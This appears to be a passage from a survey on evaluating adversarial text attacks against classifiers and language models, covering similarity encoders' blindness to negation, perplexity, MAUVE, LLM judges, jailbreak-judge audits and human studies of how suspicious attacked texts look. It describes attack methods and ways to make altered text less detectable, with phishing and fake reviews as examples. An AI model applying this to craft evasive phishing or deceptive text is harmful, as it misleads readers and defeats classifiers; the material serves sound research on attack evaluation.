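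Researchers usually test encoders on pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity. According to Morris and colleagues, the encoder in TextFooler has a respectable correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on the standard benchmark. But the paired sentences in that benchmark share fewer words than an attacked text and its original often do. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) measured word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 56 in the benchmark and 93 in the paper's own pairs, which differ by about one word, as many attacked texts do from their originals. An encoder can therefore correctly rate differently worded sentences as similar, yet also give a high similarity score to two sentences when a single changed word has made their meanings conflict.

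Similarity scores can miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a 44-word sentence saying that funding "may be available" for grants to Fulbright scholars. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96. When one of the two sentences is negated, the similarity rises to 0.98, although they now contradict each other. A filter that requires a similarity of at least 0.97 would reject the harmless change and accept the contradiction.

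This is a single example with one encoder, but Chiang and colleagues tested 60 encoders. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and made several versions of each, with a synonym, an antonym, a typo, an unrelated word that fitted the sentence, or a negation. The encoders' training data largely determined what they treated as similar:

- Encoders trained only on questions and answers hardly reacted to negation. Chiang and colleagues explain that a negated answer may still be a valid answer to the question.
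- Encoders trained on paraphrases reacted strongly to negations and antonyms, apart from one very small model. Their training data included pairs of contradictory sentences, which taught them to keep such pairs apart.
- Encoders trained on a mixture of 1.17 billion sentence pairs were again insensitive. Most of them rated the negated sentence as closer to the original than the version with a synonym. Pairs of the kind that teach contradiction made up just 0.24% of the mixture.

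A similarity score therefore means little unless the study names the encoder. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) tested encoders on several kinds of replacement words. Synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored as high as synonyms for the right sense, and antonyms followed much the same pattern. Attacks often use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower, but a threshold can't separate good replacements from bad ones if their scores are the same.

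Specialised encoders can have the same weakness. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), negated sentences and sentences with antonyms had a higher average similarity than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar, though the sample was too small for a meaningful significance test. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces part of the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic. A sentence and its negation share a topic, so a measure of topic should rate them as similar.

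Training can reduce the problem. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an encoder trained to place paraphrases close together and negated sentences further apart. Its similarity scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ratings in a test set built for the purpose. This training helps with negation, but the encoder still may not detect a changed date or phone number.

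BERTScore, another common measure, compares individual tokens instead of reducing each text to one vector. It uses a language model to compute a vector for each token, then matches each token to the one in the other text with the most similar vector. The average similarity of these matches over the original's tokens is the recall R, the average over the altered text's tokens is the precision P, and the score is 2PR ÷ (P + R).

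BERTScore can match "children" with "kids", which edit distance can't do, but it still handles negation poorly. Suppose the attack adds "not" to the nine-word hotel review, each original word matches its counterpart at 0.97, and the best match for "not" is 0.60. The recall is 0.97, the precision is (9 × 0.97 + 0.60) ÷ 10, or 0.93, and the score is 0.95. Adding "not" barely lowers the score because it is one of ten equally weighted tokens.

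### Perplexity

Perplexity is the usual automatic measure of fluency. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely words each time. If an attack replaces the last token with one that has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 11.

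Perplexity can expose damage that a similarity filter misses. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded questions to make language models give answers that the supplied documents did not support. They adapted GCG to replace words inside a question, and allowed only replacements that were plausible according to a masked language model and that kept the sentence embedding close to the original. On one set of questions, with a small Gemma model as the target, the altered questions still had a perplexity of 13,379, compared with 278 for an attack in which a language model reworded the questions.

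Perplexity depends on the model that calculates it and on the length of the text. One strange token has far more effect on a ten-word question than on a long essay, so perplexities from different studies are rarely comparable. Perplexity also does not measure meaning. Adding "not" to "I would recommend this hotel" reverses the meaning, but the new sentence is still predictable English.

Perplexity poses a further problem in tests of machine-text detectors, because human writing tends to have higher perplexity than machine writing. Language models often choose among the most probable next words, while people write less predictably. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a generation method that picks each token from fewer than ten candidates and can therefore miss the occasional surprising words found in human text.

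A rise in perplexity can accompany either better or worse writing. Suppose a machine-written product description has a perplexity of 15, human-written ones average 30, and an attack raises the description's perplexity to 28. The attack may have improved the text by replacing stock phrases with specific details, or damaged it by changing "a sturdy chair" to "a stalwart chair" and doing the same to every other adjective. A fall in perplexity is no more reliable as a sign of quality, since a text that repeats one sentence over and over is very predictable. Some detectors also use predictability to recognise machine writing, so a successful attack on one of these will raise perplexity. Instead of treating the lowest perplexity as the best, a study can compare the perplexity of attacked texts with that of human writing on the same subject, but it still needs another measure to distinguish vivid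 writing from odd synonyms.

### Grammar checkers and human ratings

Grammar checkers detect specific errors. Morris and colleagues recommend the open-source program LanguageTool, which combines thousands of handwritten rules for English with statistics on unusual word sequences and a language model for words that people often confuse. Many original texts already contain mistakes, so *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) counts both the errors in an attacked text and the errors the attack introduced, and only the second count measures damage.

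A grammar checker can catch "A grates, lanky flick", which TextFooler made from "A grating, emaciated flick". But "Gargantuan character interaction", TextFooler's version of "Great character interaction", has no grammatical error to flag, though nobody would write it. A checker may also flag slang or product names that readers accept.

People can judge whether an attack has changed a text's meaning or true label and whether the text looks suspicious, but only if researchers ask the right question. Morris and colleagues criticise studies that ask how "similar" two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by a single word, even if that word changes the meaning. They propose asking instead whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). An attack passes if its texts average at least 4. This average can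 still hide disagreement. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 average exactly 4, but the reader who answered 1 may be the only one who noticed that a "not" was missing. For grammar, they suggest showing people both versions and asking whether the changes introduced errors.

To test whether attacked texts keep their true label, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* has people classify both attacked and original texts, then compares their accuracy. If people label the originals correctly but often mislabel the attacked versions, many of the attacked texts are invalid. The study measures naturalness partly by whether readers suspect that a text has been altered and whether they can point to the altered words.

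People are too slow and expensive to rate every candidate during a search, so most attacks use automatic filters and leave human ratings for a sample of the results. Ratings of meaning or grammar also measure little of a text's usefulness, which depends on its purpose. For a complaint, a researcher could list the facts it has to convey and count how many are still there after the attack. For a phishing message, the test might be whether a reader would know which link to open or which number to call. Raters could easily mark the message "meaning preserved" without noticing that the phone number is wrong.

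### MAUVE

MAUVE compares two collections of texts, usually one written by people and one generated by a model, and gives a higher score when they are more alike. In a test of an attack, the second collection can be the attacked texts. A language model first turns each text into a vector. The official *MAUVE* software uses GPT-2 large by default. A clustering algorithm then sorts the vectors from both collections into clusters of similar texts, and the software calculates the share of each collection that falls into each cluster.

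Suppose, as a toy example, that plain, factual texts fall into cluster A and chatty ones into cluster B. The human collection P has a share of 0.5 in each cluster, while the attacked collection Q has 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B.

MAUVE measures the difference between two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖R) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

The divergence is zero when P and R have the same share of texts in every cluster, and it grows when R has few texts in a cluster where P has many. If R has none there, the divergence is infinite. Comparing P directly with Q would therefore give infinity if any cluster contained human texts but no attacked ones. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each collection with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and varying λ from 0 (all Q) to 1 (all P).

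| λ | Shares in the mixture R | D(P‖R) | D(Q‖R) | exp(−D(P‖R)) | exp(−D(Q‖R)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.037 | 0.800 | 0.964 |
| 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.087 | 0.116 | 0.917 | 0.890 |
| 0.75 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.226 | 0.980 | 0.797 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.692 |

For each λ, MAUVE negates the two divergences and takes their exponentials, which gives the values between 0 and 1 in the last two columns. These pairs of values trace a curve as λ changes, and MAUVE extends it to the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0). The score is the area under this curve, here about 0.98. For identical collections, both divergences are zero at every λ, so the curve passes through (1, 1) and the area is 1.

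The curve captures two kinds of difference. D(P‖R) is large when the attacked collection lacks some kinds of text that people write, and D(Q‖R) is large when it contains many texts that people rarely write. MAUVE falls in both cases, so both monotony and gibberish lower the score. Pillutla and colleagues describe a generation method, contrastive search, whose text human evaluators rated above its rival's but which had a lower MAUVE score. They attribute the lower score to the text's lack of variety.

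The absolute value of the score is partly a matter of convention. Without scaling, two collections with no clusters in common would still score 0.5, because their curve is a straight line between the two corners. Multiplying both divergences by 5 before taking the exponentials reduces that 0.5 to 0.004, and the 0.98 in the example to 0.67. A software setting stretches the scores in this way without changing their order. Pillutla and colleagues therefore recommend using MAUVE only for comparisons, with identical settings and several runs to show the random variation. ΔMAUVE makes this kind of comparison by subtracting the score before an attack from the score after it.

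A single text can't have a meaningful MAUVE score, because it would fall into one cluster and give that cluster a share of 100%, however good or bad the text was. MAUVE also doesn't compare an attacked text with its original. If an attack shuffled a thousand complaints so that each customer's complaint was replaced by another customer's, the collection would still contain the same texts and get the same score.

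Pillutla and colleagues recommend computing MAUVE with at least 1,000 texts in each collection. The software's documentation gives a minimum of a few thousand, and the developers used 5,000 in their own experiments. Small samples tend to give scores that are too high. A demonstration in the documentation, with only 100 human-written and 100 machine-written texts, gives a score of 0.9917. Pillutla and colleagues also found that MAUVE could not always detect differences between texts shorter than 256 tokens, and that at least 512 was preferable. It is therefore poorly suited to text messages, social media posts and most one-paragraph reviews.

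### Language models as judges

A researcher can also use a language model as a judge, giving it both texts and asking whether they mean the same thing or whether the new one reads naturally. Unlike cosine similarity, the judge can account for the difference between "would" and "would not". Sharma and colleagues ask it whether the original implies the rewording and whether the rewording implies the original, and accept the pair only if both answers are yes. "I have called four times" implies "I have contacted you repeatedly", but the reverse isn't true, so this test catches the lost detail. Because judging every candidate would cost too much, their word-replacement attacks use cosine similarity during the search and the judge only at the end.

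To check the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, two annotators applied the same instructions to 150 randomly chosen examples. Sharma and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.68 for one annotator and 0.64 for the other on whether the two questions meant the same thing. It was 0.80 and 0.86 on whether a model's answer departed from the documents it was given.

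In a hypothetical case where the judge and an annotator each accept 80% of pairs, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A κ of about 0.66 would then mean that they agree on 89% of pairs and disagree on about one in nine. That is good enough to detect a large difference between two attacks, but a gap of a few percentage points could come from the judge. A lenient judge would also raise the success rate, because Sharma and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the judge accepts the rewording.

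A judge can also look reliable because the texts barely differ. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a software tool that makes small changes to text, addresses this by pairing a judge with edit distance. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged 313 pairs, and edit distance measured how much the wording had changed. Tran chose edit distance over the cosine similarity of embeddings because it correlated less strongly with the judge's verdicts (a rank correlation of −0.37, compared with 0.57). Tran's description of edit distance as nearly independent of the judge overstates the case, but edit distance adds more information than a second measure of similarity would.

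As a control, Tran included changes meant to alter the content. The judge accepted 15% of them as having the same meaning, compared with 67% of the changes meant to preserve it. The judge can therefore tell the two groups apart, but these rates don't show how often it was right about a particular text. One accepted rewrite turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", which can hardly mean the same. The judge also often reported a changed meaning when the edits had only altered characters, for example by using lookalike letters. Tran treats the low scores for these edits as expected, but also says that a reader would recover the original meaning. If so, the judge was wrong.

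*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for a different use of judges. Researchers who try to make language models produce harmful answers often use a judge to decide whether they have succeeded. The audit compared four such judges with 6,642 human-verified labels, 2,370 from its own researchers and 4,272 from hired labellers. (One passage in the paper gives the total as 6,442.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Combining their verdicts didn't solve the problem, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

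These results don't carry over directly to judgements of meaning, because the four judges were models specialised in safety that assessed whether an answer was harmful, not whether two texts had the same meaning. People also labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly, so accuracy on a full set of answers would probably be higher.

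The audit is still relevant to attacks on classifiers because it shows how a search can exploit a judge's mistakes. One of the attacks tried up to 10,000 times per request and kept an answer that a judge labelled harmful, so the judge had thousands of chances to make a mistake in the attack's favour. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but its rate was the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. An attack that uses a judge to filter rewritten texts runs the same risk. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of spoiled texts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 spoiled versions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The audit's remedy for harmful answers was to collect several flagged examples for each request instead of stopping at the first.

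## What do human readers notice in attacked texts?

Researchers who show people attacked texts ask about each text's label, its meaning, how natural it sounds, or whether a computer has altered it. The answers depend on the attack and on how the researchers ask. Most of these studies tested attacks from 2018 to 2020 on film and restaurant reviews, so they largely show how those older attacks read. In two later studies, from 2025 and 2026, people read texts that language models wrote or rewrote.

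### Attacks of equal strength

An attack can appear to do little damage to a text because its settings make it weak. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) therefore adjusted six attacks until each lowered a classifier's accuracy to about the same level, then compared the texts. For Yelp reviews, they made this comparison at accuracies of about 90%, 80% and 70%.

Three of the attacks shift the words' vectors along the gradient, as attacks on images do with pixels, and then substitute the real words nearest to the shifted vectors. Xu and colleagues call most of the output word salad. One of these attacks, FGM, lowered a recurrent network's accuracy to about 73%, and its texts scored 2.7 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. TextFooler's texts scored 88.5 at a similar accuracy.

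Crowdworkers rated only the three better attacks: TextFooler, the word-level version of HotFlip, and TYC, a white-box attack that replaces words one at a time. They judged 50 texts per attack at the weakest setting and 50 at the strongest. They compared each altered text with the original and said whether it was a good paraphrase. They then judged naturalness and sentiment from the altered text alone.

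On Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens, only TextFooler produced acceptable paraphrases. HotFlip's texts kept most of the original words and, at the weaker setting, read almost as naturally as unaltered reviews, but the workers still rated them as poor paraphrases. At the stronger setting, TextFooler's texts scored slightly higher for naturalness than the originals, though with 50 texts in each group, a small difference could easily be due to chance.

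All three attacks sometimes succeeded by reversing the reviewer's opinion, which Xu and colleagues call a way to "cheat". They conclude that attacks sacrifice the original sentiment to gain strength. But in their own results, HotFlip's and TextFooler's texts kept the original sentiment more often at the stronger setting than at the weaker one.

### People as attackers

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to attack a RoBERTa sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews while keeping the sentiment and grammar intact. The workers saw the classifier's new score after each round of changes, and colours marked the words that affected it most.

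Four algorithms (TextFooler, BAE, a genetic attack and SememePSO) attacked the same 170 reviews. The genetic attack keeps a pool of altered versions and develops the most promising ones, while SememePSO replaces words with others that share basic units of meaning. Separate groups of 120 people then rated the texts for sentiment and for naturalness, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Attacker | Labels changed | Successes that kept their sentiment | Drop in naturalness | Queries per success | Texts with more grammar errors than the original |
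|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 | 92.4% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 | 22.4% |

The naturalness and query figures cover only successful texts that kept their sentiment. The grammar errors come from LanguageTool.

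People preserved the sentiment no better than the algorithms did. They changed the classifier's label in 86% of reviews when they could use any words they liked, but in only 49% when they had to protect the text, and readers thought many of those successes had changed the opinion anyway. People needed far fewer queries, although the count excludes the queries used to produce the coloured highlighting.

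The readers' ratings also didn't match the grammar checker's error counts. BAE introduced errors into nearly every review, but its successful texts lost little naturalness. It changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the liest movies", which isn't English, but raters still gave the review 3.7 out of 5 for naturalness. LanguageTool found an average of 10.8 errors even in the unaltered reviews, so a few more may not have stood out.

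TextFooler replaces "dullest" with "neatest" in the same sentence. This reverses the sentence's meaning, but raters still gave the review the most negative score possible, probably because the rest was plainly hostile. Short texts have less context to indicate the original label, and attacks did worse in the next large study, which used texts of no more than 50 words.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

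The broadest of these studies is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy. They ran nine word-level attacks on classifiers of IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, and had 378 adults judge a sample of more than 3,000 texts. They recruited 178 of the adults through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the rest through Prolific, a paid survey platform.

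The questionnaire began by explaining that a computer-altered text is one in which a program has replaced some words. Each reader then saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time. For each one, they judged the sentiment, grammar and clarity, said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it, and marked the suspicious words. In the second part, readers saw four more altered texts and learned how many words the attack had changed in each. In the third, they saw those four texts beside the originals.

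| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected alteration | Clarity (1–4) | Readers saw added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 29.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 16.4% |
| Genetic (fast version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 34.5% |
| Improved genetic | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 47.0% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 43.9% |
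| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 39.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 48.0% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 50.5% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 | 40.6% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |

Readers gave the wrong label to 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the errors. Readers did worst on texts altered by BAE and CLARE, where they chose the correct label 55% of the time. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%.

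These two attacks, which take their replacements from a masked language model, were also among the least suspicious. TextFooler, by contrast, usually preserved the sentiment, but readers suspected 61.5% of its texts. For a fake review meant to mislead shoppers, BAE's changes to the sentiment are the worse fault, because a review that now seems to praise the rival product is useless to the sender, however natural it sounds.

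Readers were much more likely to suspect altered texts they found unclear. They suspected 86.8% of those whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". They correctly marked 45% of the altered words in texts they suspected, and 52% when they knew how many to look for.

The suspicion rates probably overstate how odd a typical attacked text looks. To study the effect of changing more words, Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts from every level of alteration up to 40% of the words, and suspicion rose with the number of changed words. In the first part of the study, more than three quarters of the judgements of TextFooler's texts were of texts with over 20% of their words changed, whereas TextFooler changed an average of 16.7% of the words in film-review sentences in its original tests. The two genetic attacks never change more than 20%, which may explain part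 of their good results.

### The grammar results

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers saw grammar errors in 38.9% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool flagged only 17.7%. They also report no positive link between grammaticality and perceived naturalness. Readers in the study suspected 44.6% of the texts in which they saw errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none, which would suggest that grammar errors make a text look more human.

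The wording of the questionnaire makes this doubtful. The question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant the text had no grammar errors. If the analysis treated "yes" as "errors exist", the finding is reversed: readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they thought ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they thought correct.

A reversal would also explain other odd results. When the texts were judged alone, CLARE's had the highest reported error rate (53.8%) and BERT-Attack's the lowest (23.7%). When they were compared with the originals, CLARE's had the lowest rate of added errors and BERT-Attack's the highest. Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.91, although one would expect it to be positive. Readers also seemed to report fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while LanguageTool found more in them.

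Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute these differences to people perceiving errors differently from a checker with fixed rules, and caution that the two grammar questions used different texts. The paper doesn't give enough detail to settle the matter, so the lack of a link between grammar and naturalness is too uncertain to rely on. The 38.9% could even be the share of texts that readers found correct. The third part provides a firmer basis for comparison with LanguageTool because it asked readers directly whether the attack had introduced errors. They said yes for 40.6% of the texts, more than twice the checker's rate.

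### Degrees of suspicion

A reader who notices one odd word may be slightly suspicious but not ready to call the text altered. Tonni, Faustini and Dras therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025), from 1 ("very confident that written by a human") to 5 ("very confident that it is altered by a computer"). They collected 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

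| Text | Mean suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.05 | 17% |
| Genetic | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi (misspellings) | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

Every average rating falls on the human side of the midpoint. The differences between unaltered sentences and those from the genetic attack and TextFooler were close to statistically significant but didn't reach that threshold. Readers often disagreed, and only 43 of the 315 sentences with three ratings got the same score from all three people. They disagreed most about BAE's sentences, perhaps because some people noticed a word that others missed.

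These readers had much more trouble telling altered texts from unaltered ones than readers in the 2023 study did. Tonni and colleagues try to reconcile the results by counting every score above 1 as suspicion. Under that rule, 71% of the altered sentences count as suspicious, which is closer to the 60% in the 2023 study, but so do 61% of the unaltered sentences, compared with 21% in that study. The gap between altered and unaltered texts is 10 percentage points with or without the rule, against 39 in the 2023 study. The heavily altered texts in the 2023 study may explain some of the difference.

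The ranking of the attacks changed too. Readers found BAE more suspicious than TextFooler in this study but less suspicious in the 2023 study, and Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why. One difference is that only the 2023 study chose its texts to cover a range of alteration levels. The genetic attack, however, was the least suspicious in both studies.

### Predicting suspicion automatically

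If a program could predict these ratings, an attacker could use it to discard suspicious texts, and a researcher could test thousands of texts without paying readers. The usual similarity measures predict the ratings poorly, since a text can be close to its original and still contain one glaring word. Tonni and colleagues compared 11 of these measures, including BERTScore, with the human ratings, and none had a correlation stronger than −0.14.

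They then trained models to predict the ratings. The best one averaged two predictions, one from BERT, based on the sentence itself, and one from a model that used 322 numerical features, such as the share of words changed, grammar scores and a suspicion score from GPT-4. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the human ratings, explaining roughly a quarter of the variation. It did best on unaltered sentences (0.50) and misspellings (0.49), and poorly on BAE's texts (0.15), which readers found the most suspicious. Part of the error is unavoidable because the readers didn't agree with each other.

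Even this modest predictor made some texts less suspicious. Tonni and colleagues added it to TextFooler as another filter, which rejected any version with a predicted score above 2.5. In one review, the ordinary attack changed "the skirmishes for power" to "the intermingled for power", while the filtered attack changed it to "the struggles for power". Readers who saw both versions of 23 texts preferred the filtered one in 18 cases, and mean suspicion fell from 2.61 to 2.26 on the 1–5 scale. The test was small, and Tonni and colleagues had picked texts that the predictor rated as particularly bad, so the average text would probably improve less.

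### How the design of a study changes what readers notice

Readers can notice changes they would otherwise miss when they see the original text. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, HotFlip's texts could seem natural until they were compared with the originals, when they seemed unfaithful. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) studied attacks on language models that review research papers. Extra punctuation stood out when people compared an altered paper with a clean copy, but without a warning they could easily have taken it for a typo or a quirk of style. Synonym substitutions were hard to find even for people who knew that someone had attacked the paper.

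Side-by-side tests are good for checking whether an attack has kept the meaning, but they overstate how suspicious the attacked text looks to a reader who has no original to compare it with, such as someone who receives a phishing email.

Telling readers to look for tampering makes them more suspicious of both altered and unaltered text, but no better at telling the two apart. Morris and colleagues proposed the test that later studies adopted, in which judges see a shuffled mix of real and attacked texts and guess which ones a computer has altered. Tonni and colleagues tried a version in which they truthfully told readers that most of the sentences were altered. Mean suspicion rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered sentences and rose more, from 2.05 to 2.42, for unaltered ones.

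A high share of altered texts can also make readers look more perceptive than they are. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes a quiz for people from the academic integrity community, who had to say which of ten Wikipedia excerpts a machine had paraphrased. The paraphrases came from SpinnerChief, an older rewriting tool. The 32 participants averaged 65.6%, with scores from 20% to 100%. Since six of the ten excerpts were paraphrases, anyone who answered "paraphrased" every time would have scored 60%. Small slips, such as lowercase letters in acronyms, revealed some of the paraphrases. The researchers expect readers to do worse when nobody has asked them to watch for paraphrases.

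The choice of readers also matters. In the 2023 study, people with professional proficiency in English suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited working proficiency. All of these readers were volunteers or paid raters with nothing to lose by being wrong. A customer who gets an email about a locked bank account knows how her bank normally writes to her, which could make her harder to fool than a rater, but haste and worry about her money could make her easier to fool. We can't tell from ratings of film reviews which effect is stronger.

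### Texts that language models write or rewrite

Word-replacement attacks leave odd words behind, while language models leave different traces. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, when they asked people to separate human-written articles from machine-written ones. Each of their five experiments used 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, which newer models have since replaced. In one experiment the machine-written articles were also paraphrased, and in another o1-pro was instructed to make its text seem human.

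In a study by Russell and colleagues, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than chance. They recognised 56.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, but were confident in their answers. Five people who often used language models for writing recognised 92.7% of the machine-written articles in the same set. The majority vote of these five was wrong about one of the 300 articles across all five experiments, and paraphrasing didn't lower its accuracy.

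The majority vote hides large differences between individuals. One of the five recognised none of the 30 articles that o1-pro had tried to make seem human, while another recognised all of them. The less experienced group saw only articles produced without any attempt at evasion, so the study doesn't show whether paraphrasing would fool ordinary readers more often.

The experienced readers looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammar mistakes than models do. The inexperienced readers assumed the opposite and took any fancy word as a sign of a machine. A clumsy synonym might therefore seem like machine writing to an inexperienced reader and human writing to an experienced one.

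Readers can recognise a machine's style without noticing an attack. A reader may correctly guess that a language model wrote a complaint and still believe the complaint, since many honest people use such models to write. But someone submitting a model's essay as their own work needs to keep the reader from recognising the style.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, tested rewriting as an attack on a classifier that labels personal accounts as truthful or deceptive. People and the language model Llama 3.3 each had up to ten attempts to change an account's label by rewriting it, and saw the classifier's score after every attempt. In the final comparison, Llama got 90.6% of the deceptive accounts labeled truthful, while people managed 52.7%. People got 52.2% of the truthful accounts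 labeled deceptive, while Llama managed only 4.2%.

Before calculating these rates, Pfründer and colleagues had 349 other people check whether the rewrites preserved the meaning. Each reader saw a three-sentence summary of an original account with either the original or a rewrite, and rated how realistically the account followed from the summary. Llama's rewrites scored as well as the originals, but the human rewrites scored lower, and the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated, about a quarter of the total.

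This agrees with Mozes and colleagues' finding that people who attack a classifier often change the text's meaning. It's weaker evidence that Llama's rewrites were faithful. One summary says only that the family moved house, got a new dog, enjoyed having it and still had to train it. A rewrite could fit that summary even if it changed the dog's breed, the month of the move and the name of the town.

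## How many successful attacks remain valid when quality is checked?

Success rates count every text that passes an attack's own filters, so looser filters give higher rates. Morris and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They grouped the conditions that attacks claim to meet into four kinds: an altered text should preserve the original's meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay within a set edit distance, and not look tampered with. They checked two synonym attacks on all of these conditions except edit distance, which a program can enforce exactly. They then tightened one attack's limits until readers accepted most of its texts, and ran it again.

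### Limits based on readers' ratings

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against an older recurrent network. They took samples of 100 successful examples. For each example, ten crowdworkers saw the altered text beside the original, with the changed characters highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average rating was 3.28 out of 5 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack. A 3 meant "not sure", and Morris and colleagues require a 4. Jin and colleagues had presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would give.

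LanguageTool found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's, or 38% overall. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as using the wrong verb form after "to" ("want to knew"), which appeared twice in the originals and 123 times in the 3,115 altered texts. Crowdworkers who were shown a mix of real film-review sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler classified 69.2% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 57% of the altered sentences and wrongly suspected 19% of the real ones.

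To find better limits, Morris and colleagues showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement at 0.9. TextFooler's minimum is 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' paper, though Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5. Keeping the word-similarity minimum at 0.9, Morris and colleagues then generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate 100 texts from each. They chose 0.98, where the average worker agreed that the meaning was intact. They also rejected any replacement that made LanguageTool report a new error.

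The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches like TextFooler but obeys the stricter limits. Its ratings for meaning averaged 4.18 on film-review sentences (MR) and 4.06 on full film reviews (IMDB), but its 3.94 on Yelp reviews was slightly short of the required 4. Workers' accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. However, the attack rarely succeeded. The first two columns of figures below compare TextFooler with TFAdjusted, and the others show the results after Morris and colleagues removed one of the three strict limits. SNLI and MNLI are textual entailment datasets.

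| Dataset | TextFooler | All strict limits | No sentence limit | No word limit | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 31.2% | 69.8% | 9.0% |
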